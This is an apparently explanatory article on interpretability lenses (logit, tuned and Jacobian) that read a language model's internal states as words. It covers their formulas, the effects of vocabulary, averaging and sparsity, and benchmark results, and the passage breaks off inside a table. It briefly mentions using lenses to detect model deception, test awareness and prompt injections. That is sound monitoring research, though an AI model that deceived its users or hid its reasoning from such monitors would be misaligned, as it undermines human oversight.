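# Evaluating interpretability lenses: how vocabulary, averaging and sparsity shape what they show about a language model

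## How a lens reads a model's internal state as words

An interpretability lens turns a language model's internal state into a ranked list of words. That state consists of long lists of numbers that people cannot interpret by looking at them. A lens translates the numbers at one point in the computation into the model's vocabulary, so that researchers can look for concepts the model has worked out but not written down. Researchers use lenses to study how models reason and, more recently, to look for signs that a model is deceiving its users or has detected that it is being tested. The list depends on both the model and how the lens is built, and the two influences are hard to separate.

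### From text to scores

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are items from a fixed vocabulary, usually words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Given any stretch of text, a language model predicts what comes next by assigning a probability to every token in its vocabulary.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which keep a separate vector, called the residual stream, at each token position. Each layer between input and output reads from this vector and adds an update to it. Within a layer, attention brings in information from earlier positions, and the MLP block processes what is already at the current position. The largest GPT-2 has 48 layers, and its residual stream has 1,600 entries at each position.

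After the last layer, the model rescales the vector and multiplies it by a fixed table called the unembedding matrix, or W_U, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The multiplication compares the vector with each row and produces one number per token, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into next-token probabilities that add up to one, with higher logits giving higher probabilities.

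### One prompt, layer by layer

For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the correct next token is "8". Reaching it takes two steps: the animal is a spider, and spiders have eight legs. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, so it is an intermediate concept that the model must work out along the way.

At the first layer, the vector at the end of the prompt encodes little more than the word "is". Attention then adds information about legs, animals and webs from earlier positions, and by the last layer the vector yields "8". In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) applied a new lens to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 as it processed this prompt. They found "spider" in the readout, the ranked list of tokens, at the middle layers. They report that, across many prompts, readouts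 from roughly the first third of this model are mostly noise. Abstract content appears from about 38% to about 92% of the model's depth, which they call the workspace layers, and later readouts become predictions of the next token.

*J-Space* (2026), a beginner's walk-through on the website Hugging Face, compares two lenses on a similar prompt, "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", using Google's open model Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers. With the older logit lens, the lower layers give tentative continuations such as "been", "not" and "a"; "spider" and "legs" appear only after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29. With the newer Jacobian lens, "spiders" appears at layer 21 and tops the list from layer 22 to layer 24, before "legs" and "claws" replace it. Both lenses were applied to the same computation, so the gap of about five layers in when the spider appears is entirely due to the lenses.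 One prompt is not enough to tell which lens comes closer to showing when the model identified the animal.

### Concepts as directions

A vector of 1,600 numbers is an arrow in a space of 1,600 dimensions. Most work with lenses assumes that a concept corresponds to a direction in that space. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) formalizes this simply by giving each concept its own vector and treating the model's state as the sum of the vectors for all the concepts present. Under this assumption, a researcher can measure how much "spider" a state contains by taking the inner product of the state with the spider direction, which means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. Adding the spider direction to the state should strengthen the concept, and subtracting it should weaken the concept.

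A lens gives each token in the vocabulary a direction, called its lens vector. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) writes in this form the Jacobian lens, which ranks tokens by the inner product of their lens vectors with the model's internal state, largest first.

Neel Nanda (2026), in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, argues that keeping a consistent direction for each concept is efficient. When a model reads the name "Michael Jordan", it retrieves "basketball" and "Chicago" before any question about them appears, and many later parts of the network may need those facts. One shared direction per concept lets all of those parts access it in the same way, much like a common interface in well-organized software. Nanda expects exceptions where only one part of the network uses a concept.

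*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) collects experimental evidence for and against the hypothesis. In Claude 3 Sonnet, an earlier Anthropic model, researchers found a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge, and strengthening it made the model more likely to write about the bridge. But in GPT2-small and Mistral 7B, the representations of the days of the week lie on a circle, which no single direction can capture.

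Results also depend a good deal on how the researcher defines the concept. One team used linear probes to study a model trained on the board game Othello. These probes are simple classifiers trained on labeled examples to detect one chosen concept in a state. Probes for "black stone" and "white stone" were only 62–75% accurate, while probes for "my stone" and "your stone" reached 99%. According to the survey, the mathematical results that derive concept directions from a model's design cover only the last layer. Lenses are of interest at the earlier layers, where the assumption has to rest on experiments.

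Directions can also come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which learns a dictionary of them from a large sample of states and represents each state as a sum of a few. Unlike lens vectors, which are already labeled with their tokens, SAE directions have no labels, so someone has to interpret each one, usually from the texts that activate it most.

### The lens family

The first lens was the logit lens, which nostalgebraist (2020) introduced in *interpreting GPT*. It applied GPT-2's output step directly to the vectors from intermediate layers, skipping the remaining layers. The resulting guesses often made sense, and they got closer to the final prediction with each layer.

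This method could have failed, because each layer could in principle rotate the whole space, which would preserve all the information but turn every intermediate readout into gibberish. *interpreting GPT* attributes its success to the way a transformer's layers add updates to a running total. Training favors small updates, so the coordinates tend to keep the same meaning from layer to layer. The post also cautions that the vectors probably hold information that scores over tokens cannot reveal, and this caveat applies to every later lens.

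In some other models, the coordinates changed between layers. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found that the logit lens gave no interpretable predictions for GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. Their tuned lens adds a learned correction at each layer, trained to make the readout match the model's final prediction as closely as possible. This makes it well suited to predicting what the model will say, but less suited to finding intermediate concepts. Gurnee and colleagues report that on prompts with an unstated middle step, the tuned lens tends to show the answer instead of that step.

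Gurnee and colleagues introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in July 2026. It corrects for the change of coordinates without training a predictor. To build it, they measured how small changes to an intermediate state alter the model's late-layer states, at the same position and at later ones, and averaged the effect over a thousand texts.

All three methods end with the model's own output step. They differ in the transport map, the function applied before that step to convert an intermediate vector into the final layer's coordinates. The logit lens has no transport map.

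### Three choices that shape the list

A lens can show only the tokens in its vocabulary. Suppose a model internally represents that a story is about ice cream, but the vocabulary has no single token for "ice cream". The lens might list "ice", "cold" and "cream", and a hurried reader could conclude that the story is about winter. Gurnee and colleagues describe a real case in which "prompt injection" (the term for text planted to hijack a model) appears in their readouts as the separate tokens "prompt" and "injection", which the reader has to put together.

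A different vocabulary can also reveal concepts that a lens would otherwise miss. The Chinese model Qwen 3.6 27B has single tokens for whole phrases such as "what does it mean". In a preliminary finding, Nanda and two collaborators saw these tokens in its readouts on ambiguous sentences, including crossword clues and lines of poetry. Nanda suspects that English-language models represent something similar but lack a token for it.

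The next choice is which contexts the lens averages over. The logit lens uses no texts, but the tuned lens and the J-lens both depend on the texts used to fit them. In recipes, a state that carries "duck" tends to lead on to "roast" and "orange". If a J-lens were fitted only on recipes and then applied to a passage about a pond, those words could move up the list and misleadingly suggest that the model was representing something about cooking. Averaging over many kinds of text is meant to cancel such local associations. Gurnee and colleagues average because the effects measured on a single prompt mix the model's general disposition to voice a concept with its use of the concept in that prompt. The ranking still depends on the collection of texts averaged over, and this dependence is called corpus conditionality.

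Sparsity, the limit on how many concepts a lens may use at once, matters when a researcher wants an inventory of the concepts in a state and not just a ranking. An ordinary readout scores each token separately, so "spider", "spiders" and "Spider" can fill the first three places. A sparse readout looks for a small set of lens vectors that together reproduce as much of the state as possible, so it tends to leave out near-duplicates, which add little to the reconstruction. If the set is too small, it can omit minor concepts that are present, and if it is too large, it can include trivial ones. Gurnee and colleagues, whose J-space consists of the states that such a small set can reproduce exactly, usually allow at most 25 lens vectors and call the number "somewhat arbitrary".

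### Four claims a readout may support

A researcher who reports that "spider" came out on top at layer 22 may have any of four claims in mind:

1. The token "spider" scores high under this lens.
2. The state carries the concept of a spider.
3. The model uses that concept to arrive at "8".
4. The concept belongs to a privileged part of the model, such as a store reserved for reasoning.

These claims grow stronger down the list, and each needs evidence of a different kind.

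Anyone with the model and the lens can check a token's score, but a token can score high for reasons unrelated to the prompt. Belrose and colleagues compared the average probability that the logit lens gives each token with the average from the model's final layer. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two sets of averages differed by around 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By the same measure, the final outputs of a small and a large Pythia model differed by only 0.0068 bits. The gap in GPT-Neo-2.7B arose because the lens persistently favored some tokens over others, so a researcher learns little when one of those tokens scores high.

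To show that the state carries the concept, a researcher needs prompts with known answers. The score for "spider" should rise when different wordings imply a spider and stay low when they imply a bee. A trained probe can provide a second measurement, but the two do not always agree. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026) tests whether models track grammatical relations, such as who is to leave in "Anna promised Ben to leave". In a 14-billion-parameter model, a probe scored a perfect 1.000, while a readout through the model's own output step scored 0.792, the same as the model's behavior. The state contained information that the output step did not fully recover.

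An empty readout is even weaker evidence about a model's internal state. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) cites an experiment by Nadaf on 72 combinations of task and model. In five of them, vectors that encode a task steered the model's output even though the logit lens, a tuned lens and a probe all failed to decode the answer.

Reading a concept from a model's internal state does not show whether the model uses it, which is a causal question. *A global workspace in language models* (Anthropic, 2026), a plain-language summary of the J-lens work, compares information that is present but unused to a scoreboard, which tracks a game without affecting it. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) found such information in a transformer that processes sequences of brackets. Three quantities could be decoded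 from the model's states: the depth of nesting, a distance, and the bracket at the top of the stack (the one that must close next). Deleting the directions for depth and distance had almost no effect on performance, but blocking attention to the top of the stack made performance collapse.

*Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues, 2026) classes lenses as observational tools that do not establish mechanisms by themselves. The J-lens is a partial exception, since its directions come from measured effects on the model's later states. But those effects are averaged over many texts, so establishing the mechanism on a particular prompt still requires an intervention, as *J-Space* points out. For the spider prompt, Gurnee and colleagues intervened by replacing "spider" with "ant" inside the model, which changed the answer from "8" to "6".

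Even a successful exchange does not show that the concept sits in a privileged part of the model, because some other direction carrying the same concept might have worked just as well. To test for that, a researcher has to split the model's representation of the concept into the parts inside and outside the proposed region, edit each with equal strength, and see which edit changes the answer. Even if such a region exists, the lens may not show its contents accurately. Nanda is persuaded that models keep a kind of working memory for intermediate concepts, but regards the J-lens as one approximate way among several to read it, and expects it to miss some concepts and show others that are not there.

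## What the logit, tuned and Jacobian lenses compute

All three lenses fit one formula, which Pettyjohn and colleagues use for linear lenses in general. If h is the residual-stream vector at some layer and position, the lens computes

softmax(W_U norm(A h + b))

Here norm is the model's final normalization and W_U is its unembedding matrix. The matrix A and the constant vector b make up the transport map, and the lenses differ only in how they set A and b.

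| Lens | Matrix A | Constant b | How researchers obtain them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | The identity, which leaves h unchanged | Zero | No fitting |
| Tuned lens | Learned | Learned | Training the readout to match the model's final prediction |
| Jacobian lens | The mean derivative of late states with respect to h | Zero | Measuring derivatives on a sample of texts |

The formula makes it possible to work out, before any experiment, which kinds of content a lens can register and which it must miss.

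### The logit lens leaves out the later layers

Each layer adds an update to the residual stream, so the final vector equals h plus every update still to come. Belrose and colleagues derive the logit lens from this sum by setting the remaining updates to zero. What remains is

softmax(W_U norm(h))

After the last layer, the logit lens's output is exactly the model's prediction. A few layers earlier it is usually close, because the residual connection carries h forward unchanged and only a few updates are missing. After layer 10 of the 48-layer GPT-2, however, the lens leaves out 38 updates, and the vector may still resemble the current input more than any continuation. Belrose and colleagues found that in BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens's top token was often the input token in more than half the layers.

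Zero is also an arbitrary stand-in for the missing updates. If the updates have a nonzero average, the later parts of the model may depend on it, and a vector without it differs from what the output step normally receives. Belrose and colleagues also found that the way entries of the residual stream vary together differs more between layers that are further apart. In many of the models they studied, it changed sharply at the final layer. The output step may therefore decode an early vector incorrectly even when the vector holds the relevant information.

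The final normalization also affects the list. Many recent models use RMS normalization, which divides the vector by its root-mean-square size and then multiplies each entry by a learned gain. The divisor is the same for every token's score, so it cannot change the tokens' order. But it removes the state's overall size, so doubling h leaves the readout practically unchanged. A high probability in a readout therefore means that a token scores well relative to other tokens, but doesn't measure how strongly the state carries the concept.

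GPT-2 uses an older form, LayerNorm, which also subtracts the vector's mean and adds a learned bias at the end. Multiplying that bias by W_U gives a fixed list of token scores, which the lens adds to every readout. These scores reflect how common words are in the training text. When a state doesn't clearly favor any token, the fixed scores alone can determine the ranking.

The logit lens also has a place in a wider family of approximations. A Taylor expansion approximates a function near a chosen point by its value there, plus a term for its slope, plus further terms for its curvature. A jet is such an expansion cut off after a given number of terms. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Computation with Jets*, expand the model's output step around the intermediate vector h and evaluate the result at the final vector z:

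output(z) ≈ output(h) + (slope at h) × (z − h) + further terms

The logit lens keeps only output(h), so it is the zeroth-order member of the family. The difference z − h is the sum of the later updates, so the slope term restores a first approximation of what the logit lens discards. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, Chen and colleagues got more meaningful readouts with the higher-order terms, which they suggest trace indirect effects of early layers on the output. However, these readouts are a less reliable guide to what the model had computed by a given layer, since a token may appear in them because of a later update.

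In a second variant, Chen and colleagues expand around each layer's own update instead of the running total, to separate each layer's contribution. In either variant, adding terms does not guarantee a better approximation, because the researcher chooses the expansion points, which may be far from the final vector. Chen and colleagues therefore describe their expansions as ways of rewriting the computation, with a remainder that need not be zero.

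### The tuned lens learns to anticipate the output

Belrose and colleagues repaired the logit lens in two steps. They replaced the missing updates with a learned constant b, which can supply their average, and then added a learned matrix A to correct for the drift in coordinates. The resulting lens is

softmax(W_U norm(A h + b))

with a separate A and b for each layer. Training starts from the identity and adjusts both to reduce the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's final distribution P and the readout Q:

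KL(P, Q) = sum over tokens v of P(v) log(P(v) / Q(v))

The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree, and it grows when Q gives little probability to tokens that P favors.

This rewards a readout for matching the model's final prediction, even when another readout would describe the layer better. For the spider prompt, suppose the model's final prediction gives "8" a probability of 90%, spreads the other 10% over other tokens and gives "spider" almost nothing. At a middle layer, the model has identified the spider but has not yet retrieved the number of legs. A readout with 80% on "spider" and 10% on "8" would describe that layer well, but its divergence from the final prediction is about 2.9 bits. A readout that gave the final prediction would have a divergence of zero.

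The matrix can produce "8" at this layer even if the model hasn't computed it yet. If states that carry "spider" and "number of legs" tend to come before the answer "8", training can teach the matrix to turn those directions into a score for "8". The lens then performs a step that the model performs only in later layers.

Belrose and colleagues trained the tuned lens to match the model's own prediction instead of the correct answer, so that training would not reward it for learning facts the model lacks. The lens can still learn facts that only the later layers work out, which is the relevant risk when a researcher is looking for intermediate concepts.

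The constant b is the same for every input, so it can also improve predictions without using any information from the state. When Gurnee and colleagues removed b from their tuned lens for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the readouts in about the first third of the model became almost identical to those of the logit lens. The tuned lens's advantage at those layers therefore came from b.

The training target also doesn't determine which matrix to use. On GPT-2 Small, whose residual stream has 768 dimensions, Pettyjohn and colleagues limited the learned correction to a matrix of rank 64, so its output could vary in only 64 independent directions. At the final layer, the restricted lens's divergence from the model's prediction was within 7% of that of an unrestricted tuned lens. But the best rank-64 approximation to the unrestricted correction kept only 59% of its squared size, and using that approximation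 raised the divergence by 54%. Two quite different matrices can therefore predict the output almost equally well. Each implies its own lens vectors, so good predictions are weak evidence that either set matches the directions the model uses to represent concepts.

### The Jacobian lens measures the effect of a small change

Adding a small vector δ to the state h at position t changes the model's late state at a position t′ by approximately D δ, where D is a Jacobian matrix. The error in this approximation shrinks faster than δ does. The entry of D in row i and column j is the change in entry i of the late state per unit change in entry j of h. If t′ comes before t, D is zero, because each position in these models attends only to itself and earlier positions.

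The derivative measures how a change in h would alter the model's later states if the text stayed the same. *REVEAL* (2026), which applies the lens to AI agents, points out that the derivative does not include the effect of the change on which tokens the model chooses next.

Each pair of positions in each text has its own D. The Jacobian lens averages them into one matrix J per layer and computes

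softmax(W_U norm(J h))

Gurnee and colleagues give pseudocode for estimating J, which runs as follows:

1. Run the model on one text, by default 128 tokens long, and store its residual-stream vectors.
2. Choose entry i of the vector at the target layer, and add up its values over all positions in the text.
3. Work backwards from this sum with backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing derivatives in neural networks. One pass gives the derivative of the sum with respect to every entry of h, at every layer and position.
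4. At each layer, average these derivatives over the positions t. The result is row i of that text's matrix.
5. Repeat for every entry i. The largest GPT-2 would need 1,600 backward passes per text, though each pass serves all layers at once.
6. Average the matrices over all texts, entry by entry.

Written out, the estimator is

J = mean over texts of [ mean over source positions t of ( sum over target positions t′ ≥ t of D ) ]

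*REVEAL* and *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026), a study of the Mamba family of models, both state the estimator in this form. Gurnee and colleagues' main formula uses a single expectation over sources, targets and texts, which could be read as an average over targets. That reading would weight the source-target pairs differently. In a three-token text, the first position has three targets and the last has only itself. Summing over targets gives all six pairs equal weight. Averaging over targets first would give the last position's only pair three times the weight of each of the first position's pairs.

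Users of the Jacobian lens also have to choose a target layer and which positions to include. For Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues used the second-to-last layer as the target because including the last layer sometimes added noise to the readouts. *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training*, a published set of lenses for an open model, uses the same target. It excludes the first four positions of each text and the final position, whose single target would add something close to the identity matrix. At the target layer, J is exactly the identity, so the Jacobian lens is the same as the logit lens. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* confirmed numerically that its code gives exactly the logit lens's output when J is set to the identity.

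The Jacobian lens differs substantially from the other two because it includes later positions. Nanda illustrates this with the name "Michael Jordan". The next word is unlikely to be "basketball", so a lens aimed only at the next token would probably not rank it highly. The word is much more likely to appear somewhere in the rest of the text, and the Jacobian lens can detect this because it sums over later positions.

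Once J is available, the lens vector for a token follows directly. Take the token's row of W_U, multiply it by the normalization's gain, and carry the result back through the transpose of J. With RMS normalization, the token's score is

(lens vector · h) / (root-mean-square size of J h)

and the divisor is again the same for every token, so only the inner products decide the ranking. If part of h is orthogonal to every lens vector, it has no influence on the order, whatever the model does with it.

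The Jacobian lens averages effects on late states, which is not quite the same as averaging effects on token scores. Normalization makes a given change to the late state matter less when that state is large, and *REVEAL* notes that the derivative of normalization depends on the context. A lens that averaged effects on scores would account for this in each text, whereas the Jacobian lens averages first and normalizes only once, when a researcher applies it. Descriptions of the lens as the average effect of a state on the chance of saying a word are therefore approximate.

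### What the average hides

Consider three directions in the residual stream and the effect of each, per unit of strength, on the score of one token.

| Effect across contexts | Average effect |
|---|---|
| +2 in half the contexts, −2 in the other half | 0 |
| +4 in 1% of contexts, 0 elsewhere | 0.04 |
| +0.5 in every context | 0.5 |

The third direction has the weakest effect wherever the others are active, but the highest average effect. If all three are present in equal strength, only the third contributes much to the token's rank. The second would have to be 12.5 times as strong as the third to contribute as much.

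The first row describes representations whose effect depends on the context. A direction meaning "pick the other option" would raise the score of "left" if the previous choice was "right" and lower it if the previous choice was "left". Its average effect on "left" would be near zero, even if it determined every choice the model made. It might still appear in the readout under a word such as "switch", but only if it also tended to make the model output that word.

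The second row describes specialized representations. For example, a direction could strongly promote "checkmate" in chess games and do nothing elsewhere. If chess makes up 1% of the sample, the lens will barely show the connection, even when the researcher applies it to a chess game. If chess made up a quarter of the sample, the average would be 1.0 and the direction would outrank the steady one, even though the model would be the same.

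This loss is partly intended, since averaging is meant to filter out uses of a concept that are specific to one prompt. But a reasoning step may depend on such a use. The lens misses a concept that the model uses in a calculation if the concept doesn't make any related word more likely across the sample. The lens also misses a concept that has an effect only above some threshold if nearly all the sampled states lie below it, because a small change to those states has no effect, even though a large one would.

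A mean can also overstate a direction's effect. If a direction has an effect of +100 in 1% of contexts and none in the other 99%, its average is 1.0, twice that of the steady direction. Gurnee and colleagues report that the matrices they average are sometimes heavy-tailed, with a few far larger than the rest. As a safeguard, they tried medians and found fairly similar results. A median would remove the +100 effect, but it would also reduce the chess direction's 0.04 to zero. The weight is also uneven within a text. In *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) measured the size of D for each pair of positions in Qwen3-8B and found that a small share of the pairs accounted for most of the total.

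### Derivative and regression

Linear regression is another way to summarize the later layers in one matrix. It uses many pairs of an intermediate state h and the late state y that followed it, and finds the matrix and constant that predict y from h with the smallest mean squared error. The tuned lens is similar but uses KL divergence instead of squared error. Regression relies on how states vary together in ordinary text, while a derivative describes what happens when only h changes.

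Under certain conditions the two agree. The result is Stein's lemma, published by the statistician Charles Stein in 1981, which Yan and colleagues use to interpret the Jacobian lens. Suppose h follows a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve, and y = f(h), where f is smooth and does not grow too fast. In one dimension, the lemma states that

mean of f′(h) = Cov(f(h), h) / Var(h)

The right-hand side is the regression slope. The proof uses integration by parts, which moves the derivative from f onto the probability density p of h. This gives

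mean of f′(h) = − mean of [ f(h) × (log p)′(h) ]

For a Gaussian with mean μ, the derivative of log p is −(h − μ) / Var(h), which is linear in h. Substituting this into the formula gives the covariance divided by the variance. The same argument works in many dimensions, where the mean Jacobian equals the matrix of regression slopes.

The mean derivative of f(h) = h³ can match or differ from its regression slope, depending on the distribution of h. If h is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, both are 3. If h instead takes only values very close to +1 and −1, equally often, the mean derivative is still about 3, but the regression slope is about 1 because the line is fitted to two clusters of points, near (−1, −1) and (1, 1).

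Yan and colleagues conclude that the Jacobian lens approximates the best linear readout of the model's expected future states. They give an exact formula for the error that arises when h is not Gaussian, and identify a second error, from curvature, which no linear map can reproduce. In Qwen3-8B, both errors were smaller in layers closer to the output, which they offer as an explanation for the lens's failures in early layers.

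However, neither of the lemma's main conditions holds in a transformer. The distribution of h is far from normal when a concept is absent from most texts and strongly present in a few. More seriously, y does not depend on h alone. The late state at one position depends on intermediate states at many positions, which resemble one another because they come from the same text.

Suppose the model copies its output from an earlier state c and does not use h, but h and c have equal variance and a correlation of 0.8. Changing h alone has no effect on the output, so the mean derivative is 0, while regressing the output on h gives a slope of 0.8. The two values differ even if every variable is Gaussian. Yan and colleagues' derivation does not cover this case because it treats the expected late state as a function of h alone.

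If the lemma's conditions held exactly, J would equal the regression matrix, and the two methods would differ only in the constant b. Any further advantage of the derivative over regression has to come from the ways a transformer violates these conditions.

Nanda explains that advantage by comparing what regression and a derivative compute. Regression predicts what the model will represent at the end, given that it now represents basketball, so the prediction includes associated concepts that later layers tend to compute. A derivative measures how the model's output would change if it represented basketball very slightly more strongly. Nanda argues that such a small change would not trigger the further processing that a strong "basketball" signal would, so the derivative reflects what the state currently contains.

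The small size of the change can be only part of the explanation. If a circuit that turns "spider" into "8" is already active in some context, a little more "spider" can produce a little more "8", and the derivative will include that effect. Averaging must explain the rest. Most texts that mention spiders do not ask about legs, so the effect on "8" should be small on average, while the tendency to mention spiders persists across many contexts. Averaging will not remove an association that holds in nearly all contexts, so the Jacobian lens may list the associated word as well.

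### Applying a small-change measurement to a whole state

A derivative at a point h₀ describes changes from that point:

f(h) ≈ f(h₀) + D (h − h₀)

The Jacobian lens multiplies the whole vector h by J. It has no starting point h₀ or constant term, so it treats the full state as if it were a small change from zero. *REVEAL* therefore describes J h as a surrogate for reading out the state, not a reconstruction of the final state the model would reach.

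A component with a threshold illustrates the error. Suppose a later part of the model adds max(0, x − 3) to the score for "legs", where x is the strength of "spider". It adds 2 at x = 5 and nothing at x = 2. The slope at x = 5 is 1, so multiplying it by the whole activation gives 5 instead of 2. If x is above 3 in half the sample texts, the average slope is 0.5, and the lens would assign the component contributions of 2.5 at x = 5 and 1 at x = 2.

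Without the threshold, the component would be max(0, x), a function called a ReLU, and its slope multiplied by the activation would give the exact output for each input. James Golden raises this point in a comment on Nanda's review. In a network built only from ReLUs and linear layers without constants, the Jacobian at a given input, multiplied by that input, reproduces the output. Golden extended the approach to language models, including Qwen 3 14B and Gemma 3 12B, by treating certain nonlinear parts as fixed while taking the derivative. The result is exact, but each matrix holds for only one input. The Jacobian lens is not exact because it uses the same matrix for all inputs.

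The missing constant has a further consequence. Let m be the average state at some layer. Then

J h = J m + J (h − m)

and the first term is the same for every prompt. Tokens that J m favors start with an advantage in every readout, much as they do under a LayerNorm bias. A researcher who finds such a token near the top should therefore compare its score with its usual score at that layer before connecting it to the prompt.

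Errors also build up with distance from the output, because a derivative taken at an early layer passes through every later layer. *R-Lens making J-Lens more faithful on early layers* proposes to reduce these errors by changing the backward pass. It follows an existing method for tracing a model's output back to its parts, and blocks the derivative at several places, such as the variance term of the normalization. The resulting matrix is no longer the model's true derivative, but the paper's premise is that it may describe a whole activation better.

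*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* compared its computed derivatives with the effects of actual small perturbations to the network and found a relative error below one part in a million. This confirms the derivatives for tiny changes, but it doesn't test how well the average of many such derivatives applies to a full-sized state, which the readout depends on.

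## Tests on prompts whose hidden intermediate step is known

Researchers can test a lens by giving a model problems whose intermediate step they already know and checking whether that step appears in the readout. Gurnee and colleagues assembled six sets of such prompts: multihop questions (such as the spider prompt), multilingual tasks, order of operations in arithmetic, association, poetry and typos. Each prompt requires an intermediate concept that is a single-token word, and the researchers applied the lens at one chosen position per prompt.

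### How the benchmark scores a lens

A lens recovers a concept at k if the concept is among its top k tokens at any layer, and pass@k is the fraction of concepts it recovers. Gurnee and colleagues plotted pass@k against the logarithm of k and took the area under the curve. They scaled the area so that a lens scores 1 if it always ranks the concept first.

This area is close to a simple average over prompts. If r is the best rank the concept reaches at any layer, and k runs from 1 to K, the prompt contributes about

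1 − log(r) / log(K)

and nothing if r is larger than K. With K = 100, a concept at rank 1 contributes 1, at rank 10 it contributes 0.5, and at rank 100 it contributes nothing. A lens that ranks the concept first on half the prompts and misses it on the rest scores 0.5, and so does a lens that ranks it tenth every time. A researcher who looks only at the top five tokens would see the concept half the time with one of these lenses and never with the other.

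The J-lens scored highest on all six sets, and the tuned lens trailed both of the others.

| Prompt set | Ranking | Lead of the J-lens over the logit lens |
|---|---|---|
| Multihop | J-lens, logit, tuned | Modest |
| Association | J-lens, logit, tuned (almost nothing) | Modest |
| Multilingual | J-lens, logit, tuned | Substantial |
| Order of operations | J-lens, logit, tuned | Substantial |
| Poetry | J-lens, logit, tuned (almost nothing) | Substantial |
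| Typo | J-lens, logit, tuned | Substantial |

The multihop set has 50 intermediate concepts, so each one accounts for two percentage points of pass@k, and a modest lead there can come from just a few prompts. The same ordering of the lenses on all six sets is better evidence than the size of any one lead.

Gurnee and colleagues also show readouts for individual prompts, which help to explain the scores. On a multihop prompt whose answer is "red" and whose intermediate step is "Mars", the J-lens showed "color" in the early workspace layers, then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens showed "Mars" and "red" over the same upper layers, but below layer 58 it gave fragments such as "vah" and "valea". Because the benchmark needs only one good layer, both lenses can get full credit on a prompt like this, even though the J-lens is readable over many more layers. The tuned lens showed "red" from layer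 38 onward, with "Mars" at lower ranks in some layers. Gurnee and colleagues picked these prompts to illustrate how the older lenses fail, so the examples don't show how often they do.

The tuned lens scores near zero on association and poetry, probably because of the position where the researchers apply it. That position is a period in association prompts and a newline in poetry prompts, and the token that follows carries very little information. A lens that predicts the next token will therefore fill its list with whitespace and similar tokens.

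### The same lenses scored on the next token

When Gurnee and colleagues instead measured how closely each lens matched the model's own next-token distribution, the ranking reversed. The tuned lens was best at every depth, while the J-lens was worst through most of the network, with a higher KL divergence than even the logit lens.

As with "spider" and "8", a middle-layer list headed by "Mars" counts as a success on the intermediate-concept benchmark and as an error on next-token agreement. The conflict is mildest when k is large, because a list of ten tokens can include both "Mars" and "red". Gurnee and colleagues regard the J-lens's last place on next-token agreement as "a feature rather than a defect". That is reasonable if the aim is to find intermediate concepts, but the low score is not evidence in the lens's favor, since a lens that listed random words would also score poorly.

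Belrose and colleagues built the tuned lens in 2023 to follow the next-token guess as each layer refines it. Their main measure was therefore perplexity, which is lower when predictions give more probability to the tokens that actually follow. The tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens at every depth in the Pythia models and GPT-NeoX-20B, and its results varied less from model to model. A lens fitted on LLaMA 13B also worked on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it, with a KL divergence at most 0.3 bits per byte worse than that of a lens fitted on Vicuna itself. The sequence of predictions across layers could also be used to detect prompt injections, often with near-perfect accuracy. None of these tests requires an unspoken concept to appear in the readout, so the 2026 benchmark, which tests the lens on a task it was not trained for, does not contradict the 2023 findings.

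The choice of target also affects how to interpret a negative result from GPT-2. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, a small study by a self-described beginner, used 60 prompts to measure the rank each lens gave the model's own top next token. On GPT-2 small, the J-lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers, with median ranks in the thousands at early layers against 1 to 43 for the logit lens. This agrees with Gurnee and colleagues, who found the J-lens worst at this task.

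The study's other test is harder to reconcile with the idea that the J-lens captures what a model may say later. At layer 9, the logit lens also predicted each of the next five tokens better than the J-lens did, by 8 to 9 nats, which corresponds to a probability thousands of times higher. This may be partly because a good measure of sensitivity to small changes is not necessarily a good forecast. The study did not test intermediate concepts, so it does not show whether the J-lens would have found them in GPT-2.

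Two lenses can match the model's next-token predictions equally well and still list different tokens. On GPT-2 Small, Pettyjohn and colleagues compared a standard tuned lens with a version that splits the learned matrix into two factors but has the same number of weights. The lenses' average divergences from the model's prediction over 12 layers were 0.543 and 0.539, a difference within the variation between training runs. Yet the two lenses gave the same top token only 79% of the time.

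Predicting the next token and showing intermediate concepts do not always conflict, however. Yan and colleagues ran the six prompt sets on Qwen3-8B and scored variants of the J-lens on both. Their next-token score is the number of consecutive layers, counting back from the last, in which the correct next token ranks first. Their concept score counts the combinations of layer and position whose top ten tokens include the intermediate concept. When they built the lens without each position's effect on itself, the next-token score fell from 0.94 to 0.63 layers and the concept count from 18.7 to 15.0. The effects that help the lens predict the next token also seem to carry some of the intermediate concepts. The concept count grows with prompt length, so it is useful for comparing lenses on one prompt set but not for comparing sets.

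### Where the lenses agree

If two lenses give similar lists at some depth, the choice between them matters little there. Gurnee and colleagues compared all three pairs of lenses layer by layer on ordinary text. They measured the cosine similarity between the two lenses' vectors for the same token, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. They also measured how often the two readouts had the same top token and how far apart their full distributions were.

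| Layers | Lens vectors | Readouts |
|---|---|---|
| 0–33 | Logit and tuned similar (about 0.9), J-lens nearly perpendicular to both | No pair agrees |
| 38–58 | J-lens and logit lens climb from near 0 to about 0.7 | J-lens and logit lens still far apart |
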